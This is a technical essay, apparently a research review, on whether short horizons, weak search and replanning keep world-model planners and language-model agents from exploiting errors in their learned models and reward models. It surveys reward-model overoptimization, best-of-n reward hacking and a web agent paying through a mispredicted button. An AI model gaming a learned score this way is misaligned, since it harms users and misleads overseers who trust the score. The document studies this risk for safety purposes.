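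One reply from critics is that the alternative moves the error into the agent's goals. Engineers have to train the desired goal into the agent, and if they accidentally reward it for pictures of flowers as well as for flowers, it may end up pursuing pictures. That agent isn't fooling itself, but the engineers still don't get the flowers they wanted. Defenders of the alternative answer that errors in the agent's goals do less harm, because the agent isn't searching for cases where its goals differ from the engineers' intentions.

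A second reply is that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its mistakes. It can also be given information about how the agent arrived at the plan, which could let it reject a plan that came from looking for loopholes.

The most relevant reply for world models is that the danger depends on which plans the agent considers. An agent that chooses among three plans similar to ones that have worked before is unlikely to pick one that its evaluator wrongly scores highly. If the agent instead searches every possible plan, the danger increases sharply, even with the same evaluator. For a planner that only maximizes a score, the size and kind of the search are what engineers can change.

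Even those who reject score-maximizing agents accept that the problem should be mild when the agent chooses from a small set of actions, but they expect it to become serious when a single action can be several paragraphs of English.

### How much fits into one step

Engineers decide how many actions a step contains. The world models that Tian and colleagues tested predict one state for every block of five actions, so a five-step plan contains 25 actions. A one-step planner using such a model would commit the agent to five actions at once. If each action had 10 options, the planner would choose among 100,000 possible blocks.

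A prediction for a whole block also leaves out what happens inside it. For a navigation task called TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to work out the five actions in a block from the states before and after them. It recovered the sum of the actions with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. For the individual actions its R² was −0.04, no better than guessing the average, because many different blocks lead from the same first state to the same last one. This hardly matters on an empty floor. But if a robot's hand swings out over the edge of a table and back within one block, a planner that scores only the final state would rate this the same as keeping the hand still.

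Longer time steps help because the model runs on its own output fewer times. In Lutter and colleagues' ball-and-cup task, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward. Engineers may therefore have good reasons to use longer steps, but then they can't assume that planning one step ahead is always equally cautious.

A robot arm controlled by four numbers, each with 100 settings, has 100 million possible actions in a single step. A language-model agent has far more, since 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^470 texts. An action can also be a program, which may run for hours, repeat an operation on thousands of files or start other programs. The agent then imagines only one step, but that step contains a whole plan, which runs open-loop unless the program checks its own results.

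A language model can also act as the world model. For example, when an agent books travel on websites, the language model describes the page it predicts would follow each candidate click or text entry. A second call to the model scores how far that page would advance the task, and the agent performs the action with the best score. The agent is planning one step ahead, and both the prediction and the score are learned.

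Suppose the site has a "Continue" button that pays for the order, but the model predicts that it opens a page for reviewing the order. The agent exploits this error if it passes over a safer button because the error makes "Continue" look better. If it would have clicked "Continue" even with a correct prediction, this is ordinary prediction error. The agent can replan from the next page, but the payment has already gone through by then and replanning may not recover the money.

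If the agent compares five sensible suggestions, its search is weak and it is unlikely to find a text that the model badly overrates. This protection comes from the suggestions being few and sensible. It would disappear if engineers had the agent generate thousands of variations and keep refining the highest-scoring ones, even with a horizon of one step.

### When there is nothing to exploit

The argument fails when one of its premises is false, as happens in some realistic cases. The simplest is a small set of actions. For a lift controller that can only go up, go down or stay put, the search compares just three predictions. If the model badly overrates one action in a thousand, independently each time, a decision among three actions includes an overrated one only about 0.3% of the time. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of meeting at least one is about 95%, so a small action set doesn't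 protect an agent that runs for a long time.

If the model's error changes smoothly across continuous actions, engineers can bound the error on untested actions by testing a regular grid. Suppose each number in the action runs from 0 to 1, and the error changes by at most L times the distance between two actions, measured as the largest difference in any one number. If engineers test a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every action is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the largest error is at most the largest tested error plus 0.05L.

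This takes 11⁴ = 14,641 tests for an action of four numbers, and 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, for a five-step plan of 20 numbers. This is a strong argument for short horizons, because testing five steps as thoroughly as one is infeasible. But the tests cover only one starting state, and the limit L has to hold for reality as well as for the model. The limit won't hold where a slight change in movement decides whether a ball lands in the cup or bounces off the rim.

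*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a model smoother for planners that use gradients. These planners calculate how to change each action to improve the score and repeatedly move in that direction. On a maze task, a gradient-based planner found plans that scored well in the model but failed in the simulator. When CEM searched the same model, there was almost no gap between predicted and real results. Whether a search finds an error therefore depends on how it searches as well as how long.

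To fix this, they looked for small changes to the recorded states and actions that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model on those altered examples. The planning score then varied more smoothly with the actions, and the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on the simulated tasks in a tenth of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues get this smoothness by altering an action but still training the model to predict the original action's result. The model learns to treat similar actions as having the same effect. That should remove many errors where the model rates one action far above similar ones, but it could also remove real sharp differences between their effects. The alterations are also limited in size, so the training does little to correct predictions for actions far from any in the data.

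In some tasks, a search finds almost nothing to exploit. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With DINO-WM, the same type of world model that did so badly on Wall, CEM's final plans solved all 50 maze problems and all 46 block-pushing problems that its earlier plans had solved. Errors surely remained in those models, but they didn't turn successful plans into failures. However, the tests only measured whether the agent reached its goal, so they wouldn't reveal a plan that did damage on the way.

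Another option is to keep every action within the range of the training data. This reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom. However, the overall success rate on TwoRoom fell from 77% to 70%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions there had been outside that range, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

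A planner can't build such a sequence if its horizon is one prediction and each prediction covers a single action. A short horizon therefore helps most when the planner predicts one small movement and has only a few numbers to choose. The *V-JEPA 2* arm comes close to this because each movement is capped at 13 centimetres, although a movement of that length can still knock over a cup.

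## How the risk grows as the search gets stronger

A planner can search weakly or strongly at any horizon, even a single step. The risk added by stronger search depends on how the planner generates candidates and what kind of errors its world model makes.

### When candidates are random

The simplest planner draws N candidates at random from an ordinary distribution, such as movements like those in the training data, and performs the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose that a share p of ordinary candidates are dangerous, and that the model overrates them so badly that any one of them outranks every safe candidate. The planner stays safe only if all N draws miss, which has probability (1 − p)^N. It therefore performs a dangerous action with probability

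1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

If p is 0.001, this comes to 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

The horizon affects this formula only through p. A shorter horizon gives the model fewer steps in which to make errors, so p should fall, but a larger search can cancel the gain. If planning fewer steps ahead cuts p from 0.001 to 0.0001, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 brings the probability back to 63%.

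To keep the risk below 1% per decision with 1,000 candidates, p, the chance that a random action is dangerous, has to be below about 1 in 100,000. To confirm this by testing random actions, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a dangerous one. The bound is reassuring for weak searches, since picking the best of ten candidates is at most ten times as risky as performing one at random.

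### When each round builds on the last

This bound doesn't apply to CEM and gradient-based planners, because only their first candidates come from the ordinary distribution. Later candidates depend on which earlier ones scored well, so the share of dangerous ones can rise from round to round.

Suppose the model badly overrates a plan only if each of the plan's 20 numbers lies in one particular tenth of its range. One random plan in 10²⁰ qualifies, so random sampling will practically never find one. But if the predicted score rises a little each time another number falls in the right tenth, a search guided by the score can adjust one number at a time and needs at most 200 evaluations. The guided search has a much smaller advantage for a one-step action of four numbers, where one random candidate in 10,000 qualifies and the guided search needs at most 40 evaluations. It has no advantage if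 the score is flat everywhere outside the overrated region.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far different searches move from ordinary behaviour. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of n random samples it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is only about 10 even for 60,000 samples. In reinforcement learning each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

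In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used 1,000 rounds of gradient-guided search to look for texts that a learned scoring model rates highly. An ordinary language model would write the best text they found about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. It scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, so it wasn't extremely overrated. A guided search can reach candidates that sampling would practically never produce, but the search does harm only if the model scoring them is badly wrong about them.

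### The optimizer's curse

In most models the errors are less dramatic, with every prediction a little too high or too low. The best-looking candidate still tends to turn out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied and named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a real value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks when the options' real values are further apart, which was still true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures.

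A planner usually has options of different real value, and then stronger search has a good side as well. Write each predicted score as u = v + x, where v is the real value and x is the error. Let both be normal with mean zero and independent of each other, with variances σ_v² and σ_x². Among candidates with predicted score u, the average real value is

u · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_x²).

The fraction is the share of the variation in predicted scores that reflects real differences. The highest predicted score among N candidates is roughly √(σ_v² + σ_x²) · √(2 ln N), which keeps growing with N. The real value of the chosen candidate is a fixed fraction of that, so it grows too. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half:

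| Candidates | Predicted value of the chosen one | Its average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

When the number of candidates rises from 10 to 10,000, the overestimate grows from 1.09 to 2.72, but the agent still does better. It does so even if the errors are much larger than the real differences between candidates, although the gain from searching is then small. An agent's predictions can therefore be too optimistic without its actions getting worse as its search gets stronger.

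Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, derive a related limit for world-model planners. Let σ measure how much the model's errors vary between candidates, since an error that all candidates share doesn't affect the choice. If the errors have thin tails, like normal ones, and are independent of real quality, the chosen candidate's average real score falls short of the best candidate's by at most

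2σ√(2 ln N).

Going from 300 candidates to 9,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter. However, the proof assumes that the candidates are chosen independently of the model's errors. CEM chooses later candidates partly because of the model's errors on earlier ones, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction about CEM, not a guarantee.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result also depends on very large errors being very rare. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of an error larger than x falls faster than exponentially as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values occasionally occur.

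Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of searching. They treated a candidate's predicted score as the sum of its real value and an error, and selected candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of real value, and the real values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average real value of the selected candidates eventually returns to that of an ordinary candidate as the threshold rises. This happens because, under these conditions, an extremely high score is almost always due to a large error.

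Suppose real values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Candidates with predicted scores above 3 have an average real value of about 1.3, so a moderate search does well. The average falls to 0.15 for predicted scores above 20 and to 0.03 for those above 100. A very strong search therefore gives the agent a choice that is hardly better than a random one but has a much higher predicted score.

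Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, the real value instead rises without limit, provided it has no upper bound. This result can fail if the errors depend on real value. In a counterexample they give, real values are again normally distributed, but the model makes errors only on candidates whose real value is between −1 and 1. The errors are normally distributed and average out to zero for every real value, but they are large enough that nearly all the highest predictions belong to these mediocre candidates. Searching harder therefore can't push the average real value much above 1.

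Many world-model planners score a plan by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. This distance can't fall below zero, which limits how good a plan can look. But a strong search can find many plans with a predicted distance near zero, and the score hardly distinguishes between them. The outcome then depends on how many of these plans really work and which ones the search reaches most easily.

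### Curves from reward models

The best-studied curves of risk against search strength come from reward models, neural networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program picks the one the reward model scores highest. This is a single choice with no imagined rollout, so a shorter horizon couldn't prevent its failures.

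Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized answers against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the small model. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. β shrank smoothly as the reward model being optimized got larger, so the later decline was milder. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also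 fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce a fall in quality. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked roughly normal, with no clear sign of heavy tails. They suggest that quality falls because the most overrated answers also tend to be worse.

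The real reward doesn't always fall as the search gets stronger, though. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common assumptions the real reward from best-of-n has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also tested a score that was exactly right except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a lower real reward. From about 50 samples on, a more cautious selection rule earned about 10% more than plain best-of-n. This roughly matches the sampling formula, which gives a 92% chance that the best of 50 random answers comes from the top 5%.

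Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on questions with definite answers, so they could check accuracy without a second model. They randomly sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small language model, without refining any, and used a reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

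These results show that even with one learned score and one decision, true performance can rise and then fall as the search gets stronger. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is for robots, because a written answer gives the search far more to adjust than a single movement does.

### Released world models under a longer search

Tian and colleagues measured the effect directly on world models. They gave CEM 148 problems on Wall and 200 each on TwoRoom and Cube. In each of 30 rounds, CEM drew 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. They executed each round's plan in full from the starting state, without replanning.

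On Wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, fell to 39% after 30 and reached 28% in a run of 60 rounds. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout, but the real distance rose after round 11. Success declined much less on the other two tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

After 30 rounds, success on Wall was 45% with 900 candidate sequences per round and 39% with 300. So repeated refinement lowered success there, while a wider search may have helped slightly. Neither more candidates nor more rounds brought a significant gain on any of the three tasks.

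Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those solved in at least one round. The rate varied widely across their 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The world models were DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, all of which predict image features. The second planner, MPPI, averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that score well, instead of keeping only a top group. PushT is a block-pushing task, PointMaze is a maze, and in Reacher a jointed arm must reach a target.

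| Task | World model | Adversarial rate, CEM | Adversarial rate, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% | 17% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% | 7% |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% | not tested |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |

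The same world model, DINO-WM, has both the highest and the lowest rates. The planner also matters, since MPPI lost more than twice the share that CEM lost on Wall with JEPA-WM.

The adversarial rate somewhat overstates how steadily plans get worse. On Wall, CEM's plans solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but no more than about 83 in any single round. Many problems must therefore have switched between solved and unsolved during the search, and some of the losses may be plans that only just crossed the success threshold. This switching doesn't inflate the drop in overall success from 56% to 39%.

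Tian and colleagues also looked for a warning sign. On problems that CEM had already solved, they tried to distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked. They measured each warning score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's predicted distance reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Scores for how unusual the predicted states look did little better, at 0.63 or less. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is, so the model was predicting an ordinary-looking success. Checking for unusual actions helped slightly on Wall, reaching 0.63, and hardly at all on Cube.

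The Wall failures trace back to mistaken positions in the training data. To confirm this, the researchers gave the model the same extra training with the original labels and with corrected ones. On 50 problems, success was 42% with the original labels and 84% with the corrected ones. A more careful data check would have prevented this decline, the largest in the study. Mistaken labels don't explain the decline on Reacher, where CEM also lost nearly half of the problems it had solved. A better model was also not always harder to exploit. Recomputing some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

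All these figures are for plans of five imagined steps, executed open-loop. When the agent replans, as most robots do, success on Wall is much higher.

### Searches that were too weak

Other studies of similar models found that planners often search too little. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search using the same scoring method raised success. On Push-T, a planner that scored 9,000 sequences and followed a single plan succeeded in 67.4% of episodes. One that scored 1,920 sequences per episode succeeded in 36.1%, even though it replanned along the way.

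For each failed plan, Jia and colleagues checked how the model scored a solution already known to work. If the known solution scored better than every plan CEM had tried, they called the failure a search failure, because a better search could have found a working plan with a better score. Otherwise they called it a scoring failure. On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than CEM's candidates with either model.

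On Metaworld, the problem was the model's predictions. Jia and colleagues found that the planner's distance score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to images of the real outcomes, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predicted outcomes. Making the search four times as large improved the real outcome only where most failures were search failures, and the improvement was clear only with DINO-WM.

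The same model can move from one group to the other. When the goal was twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT became scoring failures. This suggests that a stronger search is more likely to help when the goal is near, which supports keeping horizons short. Reducing the numerical precision of the PushT models also turned most of their failures into scoring failures, even though the task stayed the same.

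On Wall, Jia and colleagues classified 19 of 25 failures as search failures, which seems to conflict with the decline that Tian and colleagues found there. Both findings can be true if the search replaces a working plan with an overrated one but misses a third plan that works and that the model scores even higher. Success could then recover if the search became strong enough to find the third plan. However, the two groups ran separate tests, and neither test shows such a recovery.

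### What decides the shape of the curve

As the search gets stronger, real results can keep improving, improve by less and less, stay the same or get worse. The model's average error doesn't determine which of these happens.

The effect of stronger search on real value depends on whether a higher predicted score still goes with a higher real value among the candidates the search currently favours. For a version of best-of-n that picks high-scoring answers with higher probability, Khalaf and colleagues showed that real reward peaks exactly where the covariance between score and real reward is zero. A little more optimization helps while the covariance is positive and hurts once it is negative. Higher scores may go with higher real value among typical candidates but not among the few with the highest scores.

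Tian and colleagues tracked something similar during the search on Wall. They executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared the predicted differences between them with the real ones. At round 10, an average of 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20, the average was 44%. Success fell even though this average was still positive, which on its own would suggest only slower progress. Presumably the relationship had reversed on some problems, or the search as a whole had moved into a worse region.

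| Effect of more search on real results | When to expect it | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving them | Good plans are hard to find and the model rates them highly | PushT with DINO-WM |
| Helps at first, then levels off | The search soon makes the available real gains, and later gains in score are mostly error | Gradient search in AntMaze |
| Hardly changes them | The score rises for reasons unrelated to quality | A prompt that copied wording |
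| Helps, then hurts | The top-rated candidates are worse than slightly lower-rated ones | Wall with DINO-WM, best-of-n on BigBench-Hard |

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the real error levels off. It tested a gradient-based planner from 720 saved states in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The real error, measured as distance from the target in the model's features, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 updates, then was 22.8 after 30 updates and 23.4 after 90. Over the same search, the gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The later updates therefore made the planner's predictions more overoptimistic without making its actions much worse.

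By the end of such a search, the model could no longer rank the resulting plans. Liu and colleagues executed eight optimized plans from each of 300 states, and the model picked the best one 12.0% of the time, no better than chance. When the eight candidates were recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time. In a separate test, picking the best of 100 plans from a network trained on recorded behaviour gave a real error of 20.2, lower than at any tested point of the gradient search.

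In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an altered prompt raised a score for well-reasoned answers from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the answers identified defects no more precisely than before. One-shot design problems can also show a gap between predicted and actual quality without a fall in actual quality. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient ascent kept raising the predicted quality of DNA sequences, and a gap opened between those predictions and the ratings of a reference model used as a stand-in for the truth. The designs still performed decently, even when the researchers trained the predictor on a restricted part of the data.

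These curves all show average performance, and the probability of a rare accident can change differently as the search gets stronger. Suppose a stronger search raises the success rate from 70% to 80% but also raises the accident rate from one episode in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A test of 200 episodes would very probably show the improvement and no accidents. A steadily rising success curve therefore doesn't rule out a growing risk of irreversible mistakes.

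### Measurements at one imagined step

A direct test of the single-step argument would fix the horizon at one prediction, strengthen the search and record how often the agent does something harmful. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a robot. Jia and colleagues studied plans of six predictions on PushT, and Tian and colleagues studied plans of five. Liu and colleagues measured errors over shorter windows of 5 to 10 basic actions, but their planner was optimizing a longer plan.

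Best-of-n sampling is the closest substitute, especially for language-model agents, whose single action may also be a long text.

For a robot's small movements, the risk must eventually level off as the search gets stronger. If an action consists of four numbers with ten settings each, there are only 10,000 possible actions, not many more than the 8,000 candidates that the V-JEPA 2 arm's planner scored for each movement. Once a search has found the action that the model rates highest, searching longer can't lead to a worse choice from the same state. The remaining risk depends on what that action actually does. When the actions are long texts or programs, no practical search comes near that point, so a stronger search can keep finding new errors.

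## What replanning corrects and what it cannot

Replanning stops an agent from acting on predictions that have drifted far from reality. But the agent plans again with the same model, so if the model overrates an action, the next search can choose that action again.

### From one observation to the next

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup to a mark 10 centimetres away, and replans after every push. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

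1. The camera shows where the cup really is.
2. The planner searches for the series of pushes with the best predicted result from that position.
3. The arm makes the first push.
4. The agent drops its prediction of where the cup should be and returns to step 1.

Suppose the planner plans pushes to move the cup 2 centimetres each, but the cup slides 10% further than the model predicts. Five pushes without replanning would leave the cup a centimetre past the mark. If the arm replans after each push, it detects after the fourth that 1.2 centimetres remain and makes a shorter push, which leaves the cup about a millimetre past the mark.

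Now suppose the model also predicts that a cup pushed over the edge of the table will keep sliding in mid-air, and that the shortest way to the mark cuts across a corner of the table. After each push, the camera shows the cup closer to the edge, but the planner still uses the same wrong prediction for the edge, so the next push looks safe. The agent gets its first evidence of this error when the cup falls. The ball-and-cup planner that Lutter and colleagues tested had the same weakness, despite frequent replanning.

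Replanning also does not remove the model's errors within each new rollout. With a five-step horizon, the planner chooses its first action by a score that depends on all five predictions. Observing the real state keeps the starting point accurate, but the ranking of the actions can be as wrong as before.

On a real robot, even the observation a plan starts from is slightly out of date, because the scene keeps changing while the planner works. Ibarz and colleagues report that CEM can take tens of milliseconds on a modern graphics processor. In one project, they used the learned model to predict where the robot would be when the planner finished, and planned from there. A stronger search usually takes longer, so the agent has to act on an older observation or predict further ahead.

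### When feedback overshoots

Some errors persist however often the agent replans. Suppose every action moves the agent twice as far as the model predicts, which is the size of the mistake that Tian and colleagues found in the Wall model. The agent is a distance e from its goal. The planner looks H steps ahead and divides the distance evenly between them, as it would if large actions carried a small extra cost. It therefore asks for a movement of e/H, the agent really moves 2e/H, and the remaining distance is

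e(1 − 2/H).

The agent then replans from there. Starting 10 centimetres away, it gets these results, where a negative number means that it has gone past the goal:

| Horizon H | After 1 action | After 2 actions | After 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 cm | 10 cm | −10 cm |
| 2 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 5 | 6 cm | 3.6 cm | 2.2 cm |
| 10 | 8 cm | 6.4 cm | 5.1 cm |

With a five-step horizon, the agent steadily approaches the goal. With a one-step horizon, it jumps from one side of the goal to the other forever, even though it observes its exact position after every action. The longer horizon works better here because it makes each action smaller.

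Replanning less often has the same effect as shortening the horizon. If the agent executes k of the H planned actions before replanning, the remaining distance is e(1 − 2k/H). Executing two of five actions, as RoboJEPA's arm does, leaves a fifth of the original distance. Executing all five makes the agent overshoot the goal by e, as the one-step planner does.

If actions instead move the agent c times as far as predicted, the distance shrinks only when H is greater than c/2. With c = 3 and a one-step horizon, the distance doubles each time the agent replans. If the model has the direction wrong, so that c is negative, the agent moves away from the goal at every horizon, though more slowly at longer ones.

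Capping the size of each movement limits the damage. Suppose the one-step planner can ask for at most 1 centimetre, so the agent actually moves at most 2. Starting 9.5 centimetres away, the agent gets to 1.5 centimetres from the goal, overshoots by half a centimetre, and then keeps moving back and forth between points half a centimetre on either side of the goal. That error may be small enough for placing a cup but too large for threading a needle.

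For other errors, the shorter horizon works better. Suppose the model gets the size of each movement right but misses a slope that rolls the agent back 1 centimetre per step. A one-step planner settles 1 centimetre short of the goal, where each planned movement cancels the slope. A five-step planner plans to cover only a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so it settles 5 centimetres short.

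### What control theory guarantees

Control engineers have long studied planners whose model differs from the real system, mostly with models simpler than neural networks. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) places the target at zero and measures model error as the gap between the predicted and real next state, divided by the combined size of the current state and action. The model must therefore be exact at the target, but its errors may grow further away.

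Moldenhauer and colleagues prove that if the largest such ratio is small enough and the horizon long enough, an agent that replans after every action approaches the target exponentially fast. Earlier results allowed less mismatch for longer horizons. The new proof avoids this because the errors shrink as the agent nears the target, which offsets their accumulation over a long plan. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2024) derives a similar condition on the horizon and the modelling error for linear systems.

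The theorem assumes that the planner finds the best plan under the model, so a stronger search can't break the guarantee. Feedback can therefore be enough even against a perfect optimizer. But the limit on the mismatch is another worst-case figure. It covers every allowed action in every state of the region where the agent operates, and engineers rarely know it for a neural world model.

The limit can also be very strict. Moldenhauer and colleagues worked through the example of balancing a pendulum upright, using a standard numerical approximation of the true equations as the model. The largest ratio was about 1.5 millionths, and the theorem guaranteed stability for horizons of 45 steps (4.5 seconds) or more. In the overshooting example, the ratio can be as high as 1. They acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative, so larger errors and shorter horizons may work well in practice. The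 proof needs a minimum horizon because the planner ignores everything after the last step it predicts.

A guarantee that the system will eventually approach the target also doesn't ensure that it stays safe on the way. In the pendulum example, the guarantee would allow the system to reach about three times its starting distance from the target, by the paper's measure, before it comes back.

If the model is wrong at the target, as with the unnoticed slope, the agent may get close without reaching it. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, note that earlier results guarantee only that the system ends up within a region around the target that grows with the mismatch between model and system. They prove convergence to the target for problems where the system can still rest there despite the mismatch, such as path planning and inventory management.

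Engineers can also correct for a lasting error. The agent compares each observation with its prediction, estimates the constant push that would explain the gap and includes that push in its next plan. With this correction, the agent on the slope reaches the goal. *Offset-free model predictive control* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) analyses methods based on this idea and gives the first general stability results for nonlinear systems.

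The correction has to suit the error, though. The one-step planner whose actions move it twice as far as predicted could treat the extra movement as a constant push, and adjust each action to cancel the extra movement from the previous step. Starting 10 centimetres from its target, it would miss by 10 centimetres, then 30, then 70.

Feedback works better in practice than these examples might suggest. McAllister and Rawlings (2021) write that feedback alone often makes a planner robust enough for industrial applications. But Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, point out that some forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness.

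### How much replanning helped in experiments

Tian and colleagues measured the benefit of replanning on three of their tasks. Letting the agent plan a second time, from wherever its first plan had taken it, raised the share of problems it solved from 39% to 88% on Wall, from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. The lower figures are for a single plan after 30 rounds of search.

The improvement on Wall comes from two changes, because the replanning protocol for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, before CEM's plans start to get worse. The first plan from this shorter search solved 54% of the problems, so about 15 percentage points of the gain came from searching less and 34 from replanning.

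A useful comparison is what would happen if the second plan were simply another independent attempt with the same chance of success:

| Task | One plan | Two independent attempts would give | Measured with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 10 rounds | 54% | 79% | 88% |
| Cube | 64% | 87% | 70% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 95% | 85% |

On Wall, replanning did better than independent attempts, presumably because the first plan had often brought the agent closer to the goal. On Cube it did far worse, raising success by only about a sixth of the original failure rate. The planner may have made the same mistake twice, or the first plan may have left the cube where it was harder to move. The comparison is rough for Cube and TwoRoom because the one-plan figures come from separate runs.

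Lutter and colleagues tested less frequent replanning with two kinds of model, one that predicts a single next state and one that predicts a range of possible next states. For the ball and cup and for a simulated walking robot, replanning less often greatly reduced the reward with the model that predicts a range, but not with the model that predicts a single state. A planner that replans less often also evaluates fewer action sequences in total, so less searching may explain part of the drop in reward.

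Both studies measured success or reward, which can improve even if the planner still exploits the model. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) checked for exploitation more directly by comparing the return the system predicted with the return it received. Its planner takes a few action sequences from a trained policy, improves them by following the gradient of the predicted return, and replans after every action. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, the gap between predicted and received return was small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the gap is small probably because the prediction horizon is short enough, and that replanning may also help.

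The weak search may explain the result at least as well. In this version of Dream-MPC, the planner improved each of five candidates once over 15 imagined steps, which took 75 model predictions per decision. Two of the planners it was compared with used 120,000. The researchers also used Dream-MPC while training the model, so the model could learn from the planner's behaviour. Each action was a single number, and the average return on this task was only 147 out of a possible 1,000. The test is therefore weak evidence about a strong search over a fixed model.

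In another analysis, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes of a simulated running dog tended to have lower rewards when the errors in predicted value were larger. The correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. They suggest that replanning reduces the effect of errors. But the policy also responds to every new observation, so access to feedback can't explain the difference. Their other explanation, that the planner stays close to the policy's usual actions, seems more likely.

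### Actions that a new plan cannot undo

A robot that overshoots a mark can turn back, but it can't put a smashed cup back together, however often it replans.

Suppose each planning call has a 0.1% chance of choosing an irreversible harmful action, independently of the other calls. The chance of at least one such action in 100 calls is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

To keep this below 1%, the chance per call has to be below about 1 in 10,000. A robot that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 calls in an hour, so to stay below 1% for that hour, the chance per call has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million.

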